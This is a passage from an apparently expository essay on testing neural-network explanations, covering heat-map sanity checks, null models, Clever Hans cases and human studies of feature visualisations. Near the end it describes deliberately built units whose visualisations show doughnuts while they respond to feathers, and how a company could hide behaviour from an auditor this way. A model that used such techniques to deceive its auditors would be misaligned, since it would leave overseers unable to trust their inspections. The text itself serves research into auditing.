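The same picture could also be read differently. Many people write a 4 with an open top, and closing the gap makes it look like a 9. If the bright empty space beside the stem was that gap, the network may have been using a sensible feature but treated the gap as too narrow for a 4. Kumar calls the cross-bar the most important difference between the two digits, but the bottom of a 9's loop can sit in much the same place.

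An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. If the faint cross-bar caused the error, strengthening the bar should change the answer to 4, and widening the gap should do little. If the gap caused it, the reverse should happen. Making each edit separately to every misclassified 4 would show how often each explanation is right.

### Pong without a visible opponent

A heat-map can also look reasonable when the agent's strategy is unreasonable. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues trained Pong agents that scored well and whose heat-maps suggested sensible reasons for their moves. The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The ball and the agents' own paddles still looked the same, but the agents could no longer even catch the ball.

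The built-in opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can place its own paddle by looking at the opponent's. A highlight on the opponent's paddle does not show whether the agent is monitoring its opponent or using the paddle to work out where the ball is. Both strategies work in ordinary games, and only the change to the game distinguished them.

The result shows that agents can overfit to an opponent, as was claimed earlier of the 2017 Pong agent. But it came from different agents, and the 2017 agent seemed to respond to little except its own paddle.

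Shortcuts like this appear to be common. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on simplified versions of the games they had trained on. Performance fell sharply across several algorithms and network designs, although people have no trouble with the easier versions. Saying that an agent has learned to aim or to avoid enemies usually implies that it will cope when the game changes slightly. These results give reason to doubt that prediction until someone has tested it.

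### Two readings that held

Some readings have passed such tests. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) cited the 7% figure from the survey and designed their method to avoid the problem. They calculated each object's share of the heat-map total instead of interpreting individual maps. To do this, they took 50 screens from a game, added up the values inside each object and averaged the results.

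In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60% for agents trained with two algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% for agents trained with two others, A2C and PPO. If these shares reflect what the agents rely on, a change to the bricks should hurt DQN and QR-DQN agents much more. Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and measured

Δr = (reward after the change − normal reward) / normal reward

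so an agent that drops from 400 points to 20 gets −0.95. For DQN and QR-DQN, the value approached −1, which is almost complete failure. For A2C and PPO it stayed near 0. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels, and this had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other attribution methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied more on the bricks.

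They ran a similar test with a version of Pong that had two balls, only one of which could earn or lose points. The heat-maps gave some weight to the worthless ball. When an agent could reach either ball but not both, it sometimes went for the worthless one, though it usually chose the ball with more weight in the heat-maps. Swapping the balls' colours did not change which ball the agents tended to choose.

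The other example concerns photographs. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues studied networks that learn from images without class labels. A Clever Hans strategy reaches correct outputs through a cue that has no causal link to the task. Kauffmann and colleagues used a variant of LRP that marks which regions make a network treat two images as similar. For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a text logo in the corner, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck.

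They then trained a simple classifier on each network's output to distinguish eight kinds of truck and van, and inserted a logo into every test image. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row is for CLIP after they removed the internal channels that respond most to text.

| Network | Original images | Logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 |
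| Network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 |
| CLIP without text channels | 85.2 | 85.0 |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy, and removing its response to text almost eliminated the loss. The interpretation began with a pair of pictures, no more evidence than Kumar had, but it led to a prediction about the whole test set. Because the other networks lost little accuracy, the logo did not simply make the images harder to classify.

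A similar claim about fish has weaker support. The maps suggested that all three networks trained without labels responded to people in photographs of fish. Kauffmann and colleagues tested this by keeping only the photographs with people in them and rebalancing the classes. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points for Barlow Twins, 3.6 for SimCLR and 2.7 for CLIP, but it also fell by 2.0 points for the network trained with labels. Photographs with people may be harder for other reasons, so the small drop for CLIP is weak evidence that it relies on people.

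### Are heat-maps for exploring or explaining?

Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat-maps are an exploratory tool that can suggest what to test but cannot provide the explanation. The readings that held up fit this conclusion. In each one, a heat-map highlighted a feature, such as the bricks or the logo, and an experiment established that the feature mattered.

The paper also makes a stronger statement, that heat-maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships" between concepts and behaviour. Its three tests are a narrow basis for this. They cover two games and one type of agent, and Atrey and colleagues chose the hypotheses themselves, after watching the agents play and noting behaviour that was unusual, interesting or widely discussed. The tests are not a random sample of the 46 published claims. Even if they were, three failures out of three would be compatible, at 95% confidence,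 with a failure rate as low as

0.05^(1/3) ≈ 37%

The type of agent may also matter. The claim about tunnels became famous through DQN, but Atrey and colleagues tested it on A2C. In Beylier and colleagues' experiments, A2C agents gave the bricks about a third as much weight as DQN agents did. A DQN agent might therefore have behaved differently in the tunnel test, though it could equally have failed for other reasons.

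The successful tests are also a selected sample, because the researchers who made the readings designed the tests and chose to publish them. Nobody has tested a random sample of published readings, so the share that would hold up is unknown.

Whether a claim held seems to depend more on its content than on the tool used to produce it. The claims that the output depends on the bricks and that it depends on the score both held when researchers changed the feature in question. Atrey and colleagues' failed hypotheses also included what the agent was using the feature for. A heat-map doesn't show that purpose, so the reader has to supply it.

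Their tests also assume that the highlight would follow a concept the agent had learned. If the attribution method responds mainly to edges or contrast, the highlight could move for reasons unrelated to the agent's strategy, and the error would lie in the map rather than the hypothesis. To tell which is wrong, researchers would need to test the map itself, for example by comparing it with a map from a network with random weights.

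## How can a meaningful heat-map be told from a plausible one?

A network with random weights has learned nothing about dogs, so its heat-map for "beagle" should not look like an explanation, but with some attribution methods it does. A map that traces the dog's outline looks convincing whatever the network has learned, because the outline comes from the photograph.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heat-maps of the image classifier Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness. The edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heat-maps and could highlight features that seemed relevant to the image's class. The researchers warn that anyone who reads such edges as an explanation risks confirmation bias.

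### Why a map can trace the object without any learning

This is easiest to see with gradient times input. The example here is an image of a handwritten digit in which the black background pixels have the value 0 and the digit pixels have the value 1. The table uses invented gradients for eight pixels, first from a trained network and then from one with random weights.

| | Four background pixels | Four digit pixels |
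|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Gradient, trained | 3, −1, 0, 2 | 2, 1, −1, −2 |
| Gradient, random | −2, 1, 3, −3 | 1, −2, 2, −1 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, −1, −2 |
| Gradient times input, random | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −2, 2, −1 |

Both gradient-times-input maps are blank on the background and coloured on the digit. Rank correlation measures how similarly two maps order the pixels, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The rank correlation between these two maps is 0.78 if the display ignores signs and 0 if it includes them. Both maps show where the digit is, which is already visible in the image, but they show different effects of each part of the digit on the score.

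The plain gradient can also highlight edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding units are switched on. In a uniform area this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears on the map even if the filter is random.

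### Resetting the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The first starts with a trained network and its heat-map for one image. The experimenter replaces the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and recomputes the map, then does the same to each layer below in turn until the whole network is random. If the map hardly changes, it does not depend on what the network learned and cannot help anyone debug the network. In a variant, the experimenter randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others.

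The test covered Inception v3 and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised, but Guided Backprop maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Backprop computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop maps by Grad-CAM maps, failed in the same way.

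Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed its outline after several blocks of layers had become random. But the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed, much as in the eight-pixel example.

The verdict also depends on the measure of similarity. For Inception v3, Grad-CAM ranked at the top with the two guided methods on a measure that compares the structure of two images. This means its maps changed little, but Adebayo and colleagues still count Grad-CAM as passing.

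### Shuffling the labels

The second test checks whether a map depends on the relationship between images and labels. The experimenter shuffles the labels in the training set, so that a picture of a 0 may be labelled 7, and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of this training set right. The network can only do this by memorising the labels, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The experimenter then compares this network's maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images.

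| Method | After random weights | After shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Outline remained, signs changed | Digit remained visible, signs changed |
| Guided Backprop | Almost no change | Changed, but still covered most of the digit |

Only the gradient and Grad-CAM fully passed both tests, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports the same count. SmoothGrad is harder to classify because, although its maps changed substantially with shuffled labels, they did not become pure noise with random weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that they look like the output of a noisy edge detector in that case, but still counts this as a pass.

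### What does failing the test show?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method may fail the weight test because of the images used rather than a flaw in the method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond to it, and a trained network should too. Similar maps from the two networks could then both be right. Most ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since they show one centred object that matches the label.

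They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to use only part of what a random network might respond to. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only the espresso determining the label. In their examples, Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs when the network was random but only the espresso after training. Guided Backprop and the gradient both passed on these tasks.

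Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both passed once the task was suitable. But they showed this with example maps judged by eye, and they did not examine the label test. Their result also doesn't make a Guided Backprop map of an ordinary photograph meaningful. If trained and random networks produce the same map for a photograph of a centred beagle, that map provides no evidence about training, whichever of the two explanations is correct.

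*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticises randomising from the output layer down. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image network and found that the maps changed a great deal when all blocks were random.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument from heat-maps to most ways of explaining networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, testing 10,000 points of pure noise at a 5% threshold produces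 about 500 false positives.

The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and reduced each layer's activity to a set of components. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), although the network had learned nothing. As with the salmon, they left out the correction on purpose, and they expect the correlations to disappear once it is applied.

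A second experiment is more worrying, because correcting for multiple comparisons would not have helped. The experimenters trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a label from a network's internal activity, on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than chance. But probes on 100 randomly reset copies also did well, and no layer of the trained network was significantly better than the copies. Chance was the wrong baseline because much of the information was apparently available from the words themselves and survived the random layers.

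The remedy is a null model, a comparison case in which the claimed mechanism is known to be absent. Researchers apply the same method to the real network and to B null networks, and give each a score for how well the explanation fits. Then

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

For a heat-map, the score could be the correlation between its values and the effect of changing those parts of the image. If none of 20 null networks matches the real network's score, p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048. With 100 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101 ≈ 0.0099.

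The test can also support a finding. Probes for the locations of places worked better on the last layers of a trained language model than on copies with random layers, even though the word representations already contained much of the geography. But the paper overstates what the test shows when it claims that with fully random weights "no dead salmon artifacts can remain". False positives can still occur by chance, and researchers who run many tests have to correct for them.

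### Four ways to be wrong

The paper separates four kinds of failure that people tend to lump together as "fragility". Take an engineer who has looked at a few heat-maps and claims that a classifier recognises beagles by their faces:

- Estimation error means that the result depends on the sample, the settings or a missing correction. Five other photographs might have led her to another conclusion.
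- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly. A map with one number per pixel cannot describe a network that responds to combinations of pixels.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- In a mismatch, the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in brightness, whereas her claim is about what would happen without the face.

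The random BERT case combined the first and last of these problems. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models detect many mismatches. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper treats as the deepest problem because more data of the same kind does not help.

### Two explanations that fit the same outputs

The paper gives a minimal example of non-identifiability, adapted here to beagles. Suppose unit A switches on for a beagle's face and unit B for a red collar, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is on. In the dataset, every beagle wears a red collar and nothing else does, so the two units are always on or off together.

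One researcher says only the face matters, and another says only the collar does. The table compares their predictions with the network's output and gives the correct explanation in the last column.

| Test | Network's output | Only the face | Only the collar | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph without a beagle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph of a beagle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No beagle, face unit forced on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
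| No beagle, collar unit forced on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both researchers are right on every case in the dataset, and the first two explanations are equally simple, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them. Forcing one unit on by itself separates them, because each researcher then gets one case wrong. This test was easy to find because the two units were given in the example. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations.

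On this network, an occlusion map would be blank on both the face and the collar, although together they determine the output. Covering only the face leaves the collar unit on, so the output stays at 1 and the face gets a value of 0. Covering only the collar also leaves the output at 1, so the collar gets 0 too.

### An audit of heat-maps for AI-made images

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues tested whether heat-maps could serve as evidence in refund disputes (*Explaining AI-Image Detection*, July 2026). Online marketplaces approve refunds based on customers' photographs, which people can now forge cheaply. A moderator who rejects a photograph as AI-made might want to attach a heat-map to justify the decision.

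They collected 169,751 genuine photographs from product reviews and 16,776 images from ten image generators, 186,527 in total. They also had 368 edited photographs, made from 217 scenes, in which an AI tool had inserted or repainted something. Each edited photograph came with a mask of the region the tool was asked to change.

The researchers' first detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on a standard measure of detection. But the genuine photographs were in one file format and the AI-made ones in another. When the researchers converted the AI-made test images to the format of the genuine ones, the score fell to 0.7254. A second detector, retrained on converted images, relied on traces of the conversion and classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. A third, trained after both the genuine and AI-made images had gone through the same final conversion, worked better. A heat-map would have been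 a poor way to discover the original fault, because compression leaves traces all over a picture.

Kuturin and colleagues ran a deletion test on the heat-maps, blurring the highest-ranked regions first. A map passed if the detector's score dropped reliably more than it did for a map of random noise. They also included two maps made by fixed rules that ignore the detector, a blob in the centre of the image and an edge map.

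With the retrained detector that relied on conversion traces, no map beat random noise on the edited photographs. With the final detector, 12 of the 15 attribution methods beat it on the edited photographs, and eight did on entirely AI-made images. None of the three Grad-CAM variants beat it on either kind of image. The table shows some results for the final detector, with 95% intervals. The last column gives the share of edited photographs in which the brightest point of the map fell inside the edited region.

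| Map | Advantage over noise, edited | Advantage over noise, fully AI-made | Brightest point in edited region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) | 60.5% |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) | 42.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) | 17.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) | 9.8% |
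| Centre blob | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) | 56.0% |
| Edge map | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) | 65.0% |

The edge map found the edited region more often than occlusion did, and the centre blob did nearly as well. Neither the edge map nor the blob uses the detector. Kuturin and colleagues note that papers on detecting AI-made images typically show only a few maps as illustrations, so a reader cannot tell an informative map from a fixed spatial pattern. For example, a blob in the middle of the picture looks like a good explanation if the edited object is near the middle.

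The deletion test also has a weakness, because a method can score well on it without depending on what the classifier learned. Attention rollout, for example, combines the weights that an image network uses to pass information between parts of the picture. Kuturin and colleagues took a ready-made network of this kind and trained only a small classifier on top of it. Attention rollout ignores that classifier, so it would give exactly the same map if the classifier had learned from shuffled labels. It would therefore fail a label test, yet it came third in the deletion test on both kinds of image. It may find regions that matter to almost any classifier built on the same network.

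The choice of blur matters too. With the earlier detector, one family of methods did worse than the others when blur was used and better when an average colour replaced it, though neither result was statistically clear. The researchers did not repeat this check on the final detector.

They call their negative result "a statement about this task, not about attribution in general". Signs of AI generation are spread across an image, whereas the evidence for "beagle" is usually in one place, and they cite a comparison on ordinary objects in which several methods did better than a random map. The result is narrower still because most of the same maps passed when tested on their final detector, which did respond to the edits. They did not test whether the maps help moderators.

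### A blind test of one claim

The engineer can combine these ideas to test her claim about beagles. Suppose she wants to know whether the network's Grad-CAM maps really favour the dog's head, or whether she would see that pattern in any map.

1. She writes down the claim and the scoring rule before she opens any maps. For example, a map counts as "head" if its brightest point lies on the head, and a blank map counts as "not head".
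2. She draws 30 photographs at random from all those the network labels "beagle", including its mistakes.
3. She makes 20 copies of the network with different random weights, and computes the "beagle" map of every photograph for all 21 networks. All maps get the same colours and scaling.
4. A colleague removes the names of the networks, shuffles the 630 maps and gives them to a reader who doesn't know which network made which.
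5. The reader marks each map "head" or "not head". At ten seconds a map, this takes an hour and three quarters.
6. The colleague reveals the sources, counts the "head" maps for each network and applies the formula for p.

Suppose the real network scores 24 out of 30. Tossing a coin would do as well only about 0.07% of the time, but a coin is the wrong comparison if heads are usually near the centre or full of edges. If the best random network scores 21, then p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048, and training seems to have made a difference. If six of the random networks score 24 or more, then p = 7/21 ≈ 0.33, and the 24 maps would be no evidence that the network had learned to use the head.

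A reader who expects heads will mark too many maps as "head", but this should raise the scores of all 21 networks. This bias becomes a problem if random networks produce visibly noisier maps, because the reader can then guess which maps are real. A harder null model helps, such as the same network with only its top layers reset. The engineer can also mix in centre blobs and edge maps, and report their scores separately because they do not come from networks.

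*The Dead Salmons* does not propose its framework for studies of what people understand, or for exploratory work. The first limit does not apply here, because the reader only measures where the maps are bright and the claim is about the network. If the engineer first looks through some maps to find a claim worth testing, she should test it on a new sample of photographs.

A low p-value would show that these maps fall on the head more often than maps from untrained networks do. It wouldn't show that the network depends on the head, since the attribution method may be unfaithful, or that it uses the face rather than a collar under the same bright patch. To show that, she would have to change the photographs, as researchers did with the game screens. A low p-value also wouldn't show that the network learned anything specific to beagles, because a network trained on other breeds might produce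 the same maps. She could test this by using such networks as the null models.

A high p-value would not refute her claim either. As Yona and Greenfeld's argument implies, random networks may respond to the head because it stands out, while the trained network uses it for good reason. With 20 null networks, just one that matches the real score also raises p to 0.095. Using 100 would make the test less sensitive to one such network, but the reader would have to mark 3,030 maps, which takes more than eight hours, to test one claim about one class.

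## Are pictures of single neurons easier to read?

A feature visualisation shows what activates a unit rather than what mattered in one input, so the number of pictures depends on the size of the network, not the dataset. With a reliable picture of every unit, an engineer could study the network once and apply what she learned to any photograph, instead of opening 50,000 heat-maps.

### How software draws a unit's picture

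Software draws the picture by adjusting an image's pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation, usually starting from random noise. For the four-pixel score f = 2a + 0b − c + 3d, the result is easy to work out. With a penalty of half the sum of the squared pixel values, the software maximises

2a − c + 3d − ½(a² + b² + c² + d²)

and the best image is (2, 0, −1, 3). These are the weights of the score, so this one picture describes the score's behaviour on every input.

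Units deep inside a network are not linear, so one picture of a unit may leave out a lot. Some units respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, and the picture may show only one of them. Software can make several pictures of the same unit and optimise them to differ from each other, but nobody knows in advance how many are enough.

Without further restrictions, the pictures tend to look like noise. Developers therefore shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, and add rules that favour natural-looking results. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used such techniques in *Feature Visualization* (2017) and published pictures of the channels in nine layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues say the pictures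 are as much art and engineering as science. If a picture looks like a dog's head, this is partly because people chose rules that produce recognisable pictures.

### More than 40,000 pictures

Even one picture per unit adds up to a lot of pictures. InceptionV1 has over 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers, according to the *Disadvantages* section of Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Looking at one picture of each channel for ten seconds would take about 14 hours.

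Molnar also suggests showing real images, for example the four that activate a channel most and the four that activate it least. This adds more than 40,000 images. Molnar's own total is more than 50,000, which fits a count of two synthesised pictures per channel, one for positive and one for negative activation:

5,000 × (8 + 2) = 50,000

By coincidence, this is also the number of images in ImageNet's validation set, so the reading would again take 139 hours. The engineer would have to do it only once, however many photographs she wanted to explain, but she would have to start again for each new network, and larger networks tend to have more units.

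The count would be far higher for individual neurons, because a channel consists of many neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. Molnar points out that networks often contain millions of neurons.

Reading all the pictures would not be enough either. Molnar warns that many show something people have no word for, or suggest only that "maybe there has to be yellow in the images". Channels also interact, and several may respond to the same thing, so knowing that one channel responds to daisies is not enough to work out what the network does with that information.

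Supporters of the method make a more modest claim for it. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* compares a feature visualisation to a variable name, because both replace an arbitrary number with something meaningful. A programmer who sees a variable called "price" still has to read the code to find out what the program does with it. A good name makes this easier, but a wrong one can be worse than a number because people believe it.

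### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran a forward test of whether the pictures help people predict the activation of a channel inside the network. In the forward tests for heat-maps, people predicted the network's final output instead.

Participants saw nine pictures on one side of the screen that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1, and nine on the other side that activated it as little as possible. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the channel's range, and participants had to choose the one that activated it strongly. They rated their confidence and found out after each answer whether they were right. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

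In some trials the 18 reference pictures were synthetic, and in others they were photographs from ImageNet. Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs as a simple baseline that the synthetic pictures should beat. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with a margin of two standard errors.

| Experiment | Reference pictures | Photographs | Synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
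| First, 10 people | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 92 ± 2 | 82 ± 4 |
| Second, 23 people | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 91 ± 3 | 72 ± 4 |
| Second, 23 people | Only the single strongest | 73 ± 4 | 64 ± 5 |

The synthetic pictures helped, since people did little better than guessing without any reference pictures, but photographs helped more. People with photographs also answered about 3.7 seconds faster in the first experiment and were more often very confident when they were right.

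The last row matters because publications often show a single picture per unit. If people either knew the answer or tossed a coin, a score of 64% would mean they knew it 28% of the time.

The second experiment also found no significant difference between people who were familiar with image networks and people who were not. Experience with networks apparently does not help much with this task, which mostly requires noticing what a set of pictures has in common.

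Borowski and colleagues compared channels that people had picked for being easy to interpret with channels picked at random. The difference was small and not significant, which eases the worry that researchers publish only their clearest pictures. Participants' comments were mixed, though. Some synthetic pictures seemed intuitive to them, while others matched no concept they knew, and a few people found them exhausting. The researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly and could not say why. Evidently, people can match pictures without being able to say what the unit responds to.

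The photographs had an advantage over the synthetic pictures because participants also had to choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network handles real images. This reply is fair if the aim is to predict the unit's activation on photographs. But synthetic pictures may still be better at showing which detail of a photograph causes the activation, which is what their supporters usually claim.

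### Which part of the photograph activates the unit?

Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so it is hard to tell from nine photographs of dogs which of the two a unit responds to. A synthetic picture might show only the eyes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea by covering part of a photograph.

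The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a different square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants saw both copies and chose the one that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to a dog's eyes, for example, the right answer is the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

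Each of the five groups had 50 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group saw nine synthetic pictures of what activated the unit, a second saw nine photographs, and a third saw a mixture of the two. A fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, and the last saw no reference pictures.

| Basis for the choice | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures | 67 |
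| Photographs, mixture or blurred photographs | 66 to 67 |
| No reference pictures | 60 |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63 |
| Rule: cover the less varied area | 63 |

Synthetic pictures raised accuracy by seven points over no pictures, to 67% (68% in the paper's summary), and the other kinds helped about as much. The two simple rules in the table use no information about the unit, yet their accuracy is within four points of that of people who had synthetic pictures. People can do fairly well on this task by assuming that the network responds to the main object, so someone who scored 67% might easily overestimate how much they had learned from the pictures.

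The result does not seem to be due to careless participants. The two lead researchers did the task themselves, and their scores were only 1 to 6 points higher. Participants also agreed with each other more often than they would have by chance, although not very often.

A patch of 90 by 90 pixels may cover an eye and much of the face, and someone who has learned from a synthetic picture that only the eye matters would then gain no advantage in the test. The study also used only 18 units, and accuracy varied a lot between them. People tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects. Synthetic pictures gave no detectable advantage in this task, but the evidence does not rule out that they show causes more precisely in some cases.

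### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

These experiments used a network from 2014, and larger networks might be easier to read. In a network with more units, each unit could have a single function, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with nine networks. The smallest, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million parameters and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

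In the same kind of task that Borowski and colleagues used, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. About 76,000 of the answers passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs appeared slightly harder to read.

Photographs helped more than synthetic pictures in every network where the researchers tested both. They did not make synthetic pictures for vision transformers, a newer type of network, because no method for doing so was generally accepted. For the other networks they had to adjust the existing method, which earlier researchers had mostly tuned on GoogLeNet, so some of the difference between networks might come from how well the method suits each one.

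The most important result for a whole dataset came from a harder version of the task. In the original version, participants chose between the photographs that activated a unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For the harder version, the researchers kept the same reference pictures but picked less extreme photographs to choose between, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. They tested two networks this way, ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP.

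Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic pictures it fell almost to 50%. In a set of 50,000 photographs, only 500 activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. The synthetic pictures therefore seem to describe a unit's response to, at most, the few hundred images that activate it most strongly.

One objection is that a unit might behave differently for its strongest images than for the others, which would make the harder task unfair. The researchers found no separate peak at the top of the activations, only a smooth decline, which they take as a sign that the unit behaves similarly throughout. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because two kinds of behaviour can overlap and produce a smooth curve. Either way, a reader who relied on the strongest images would make poor predictions for more typical ones.

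The units people understood best in the easy task were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder task. So an engineer can't keep only the units with clear pictures and trust that those pictures also describe less extreme cases.

### The same picture can fit different units

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Don't trust your eyes* why a picture of a unit's strongest response may reveal so little about its other responses. They imagine a reader who knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest activation, and what those two values are, and must then predict the activation for any other image.

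A small example shows the difficulty. Let two units respond to the pixels a and d, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

u = 4.9a + 0.1d

v = 0.1a + 4.9d

Both units reach their maximum of 5 when a and d are both 1, and their minimum of 0 when both are 0. A reader who sees only these extremes cannot tell u from v, so has to make the same prediction for both. For an image with a = 1 and d = 0, u is 4.9 and v is 0.1. A prediction of 4.9 is exactly right for u but wrong by 4.8 for v. The safest prediction is 2.5, halfway between the minimum and the maximum, which is wrong by 2.4 for both.

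Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Always predicting the midpoint of a unit's range guarantees an error of at most half that range. For many families of functions, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, because each function has another in the same family with the same extremes but very different values elsewhere. A reader who is right about one will therefore be badly wrong about the other. For most of these families, the reader can't even tell reliably whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

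The result covers neural networks in general, including those trained on data. Knowing that a unit is linear doesn't help if it has more than one input, as the example shows. The earlier picture of the four-pixel score did show the weights, but only because the penalty on pixel size was strong enough to keep the image away from any limits. Guarantees are possible for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

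This proof has the same weakness as the earlier one about local explanations. It shows that a misleading twin exists, but not that a trained network is likely to contain one. People in Borowski and colleagues' experiments could predict activations well above chance, at least for extreme photographs, so real units are apparently more regular than the proof assumes. Readers can also look at photographs, which give them more points of the function than synthetic pictures alone, but a finite number of points does not determine the rest of the function.

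### A feather unit with a picture of a doughnut

Geirhos and colleagues also built misleading units on purpose. They started with a unit F that responded to feathers and a unit D that responded to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a real photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture or the noise from which it starts. In simplified form, the new unit A works as follows, where k is a very large number:

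B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A gives the same output as the feather unit. While the software draws a feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A gives the same output as the doughnut unit. The software therefore draws a doughnut for A, even though A responds only to feathers in photographs.

The researchers replaced the pictures of all the units in InceptionV1's last layer this way. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier occasionally made a mistake. With a second method, they gave all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 almost the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

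Nobody expects to find such a circuit in an ordinary network, but a company could add one to hide a unit's behaviour from an outside auditor who relied on feature visualisations. Switching to real photographs would not be enough to protect the auditor, because people can manipulate those examples too, according to work cited by Geirhos and colleagues.

### Do synthetic pictures take the same route as photographs?

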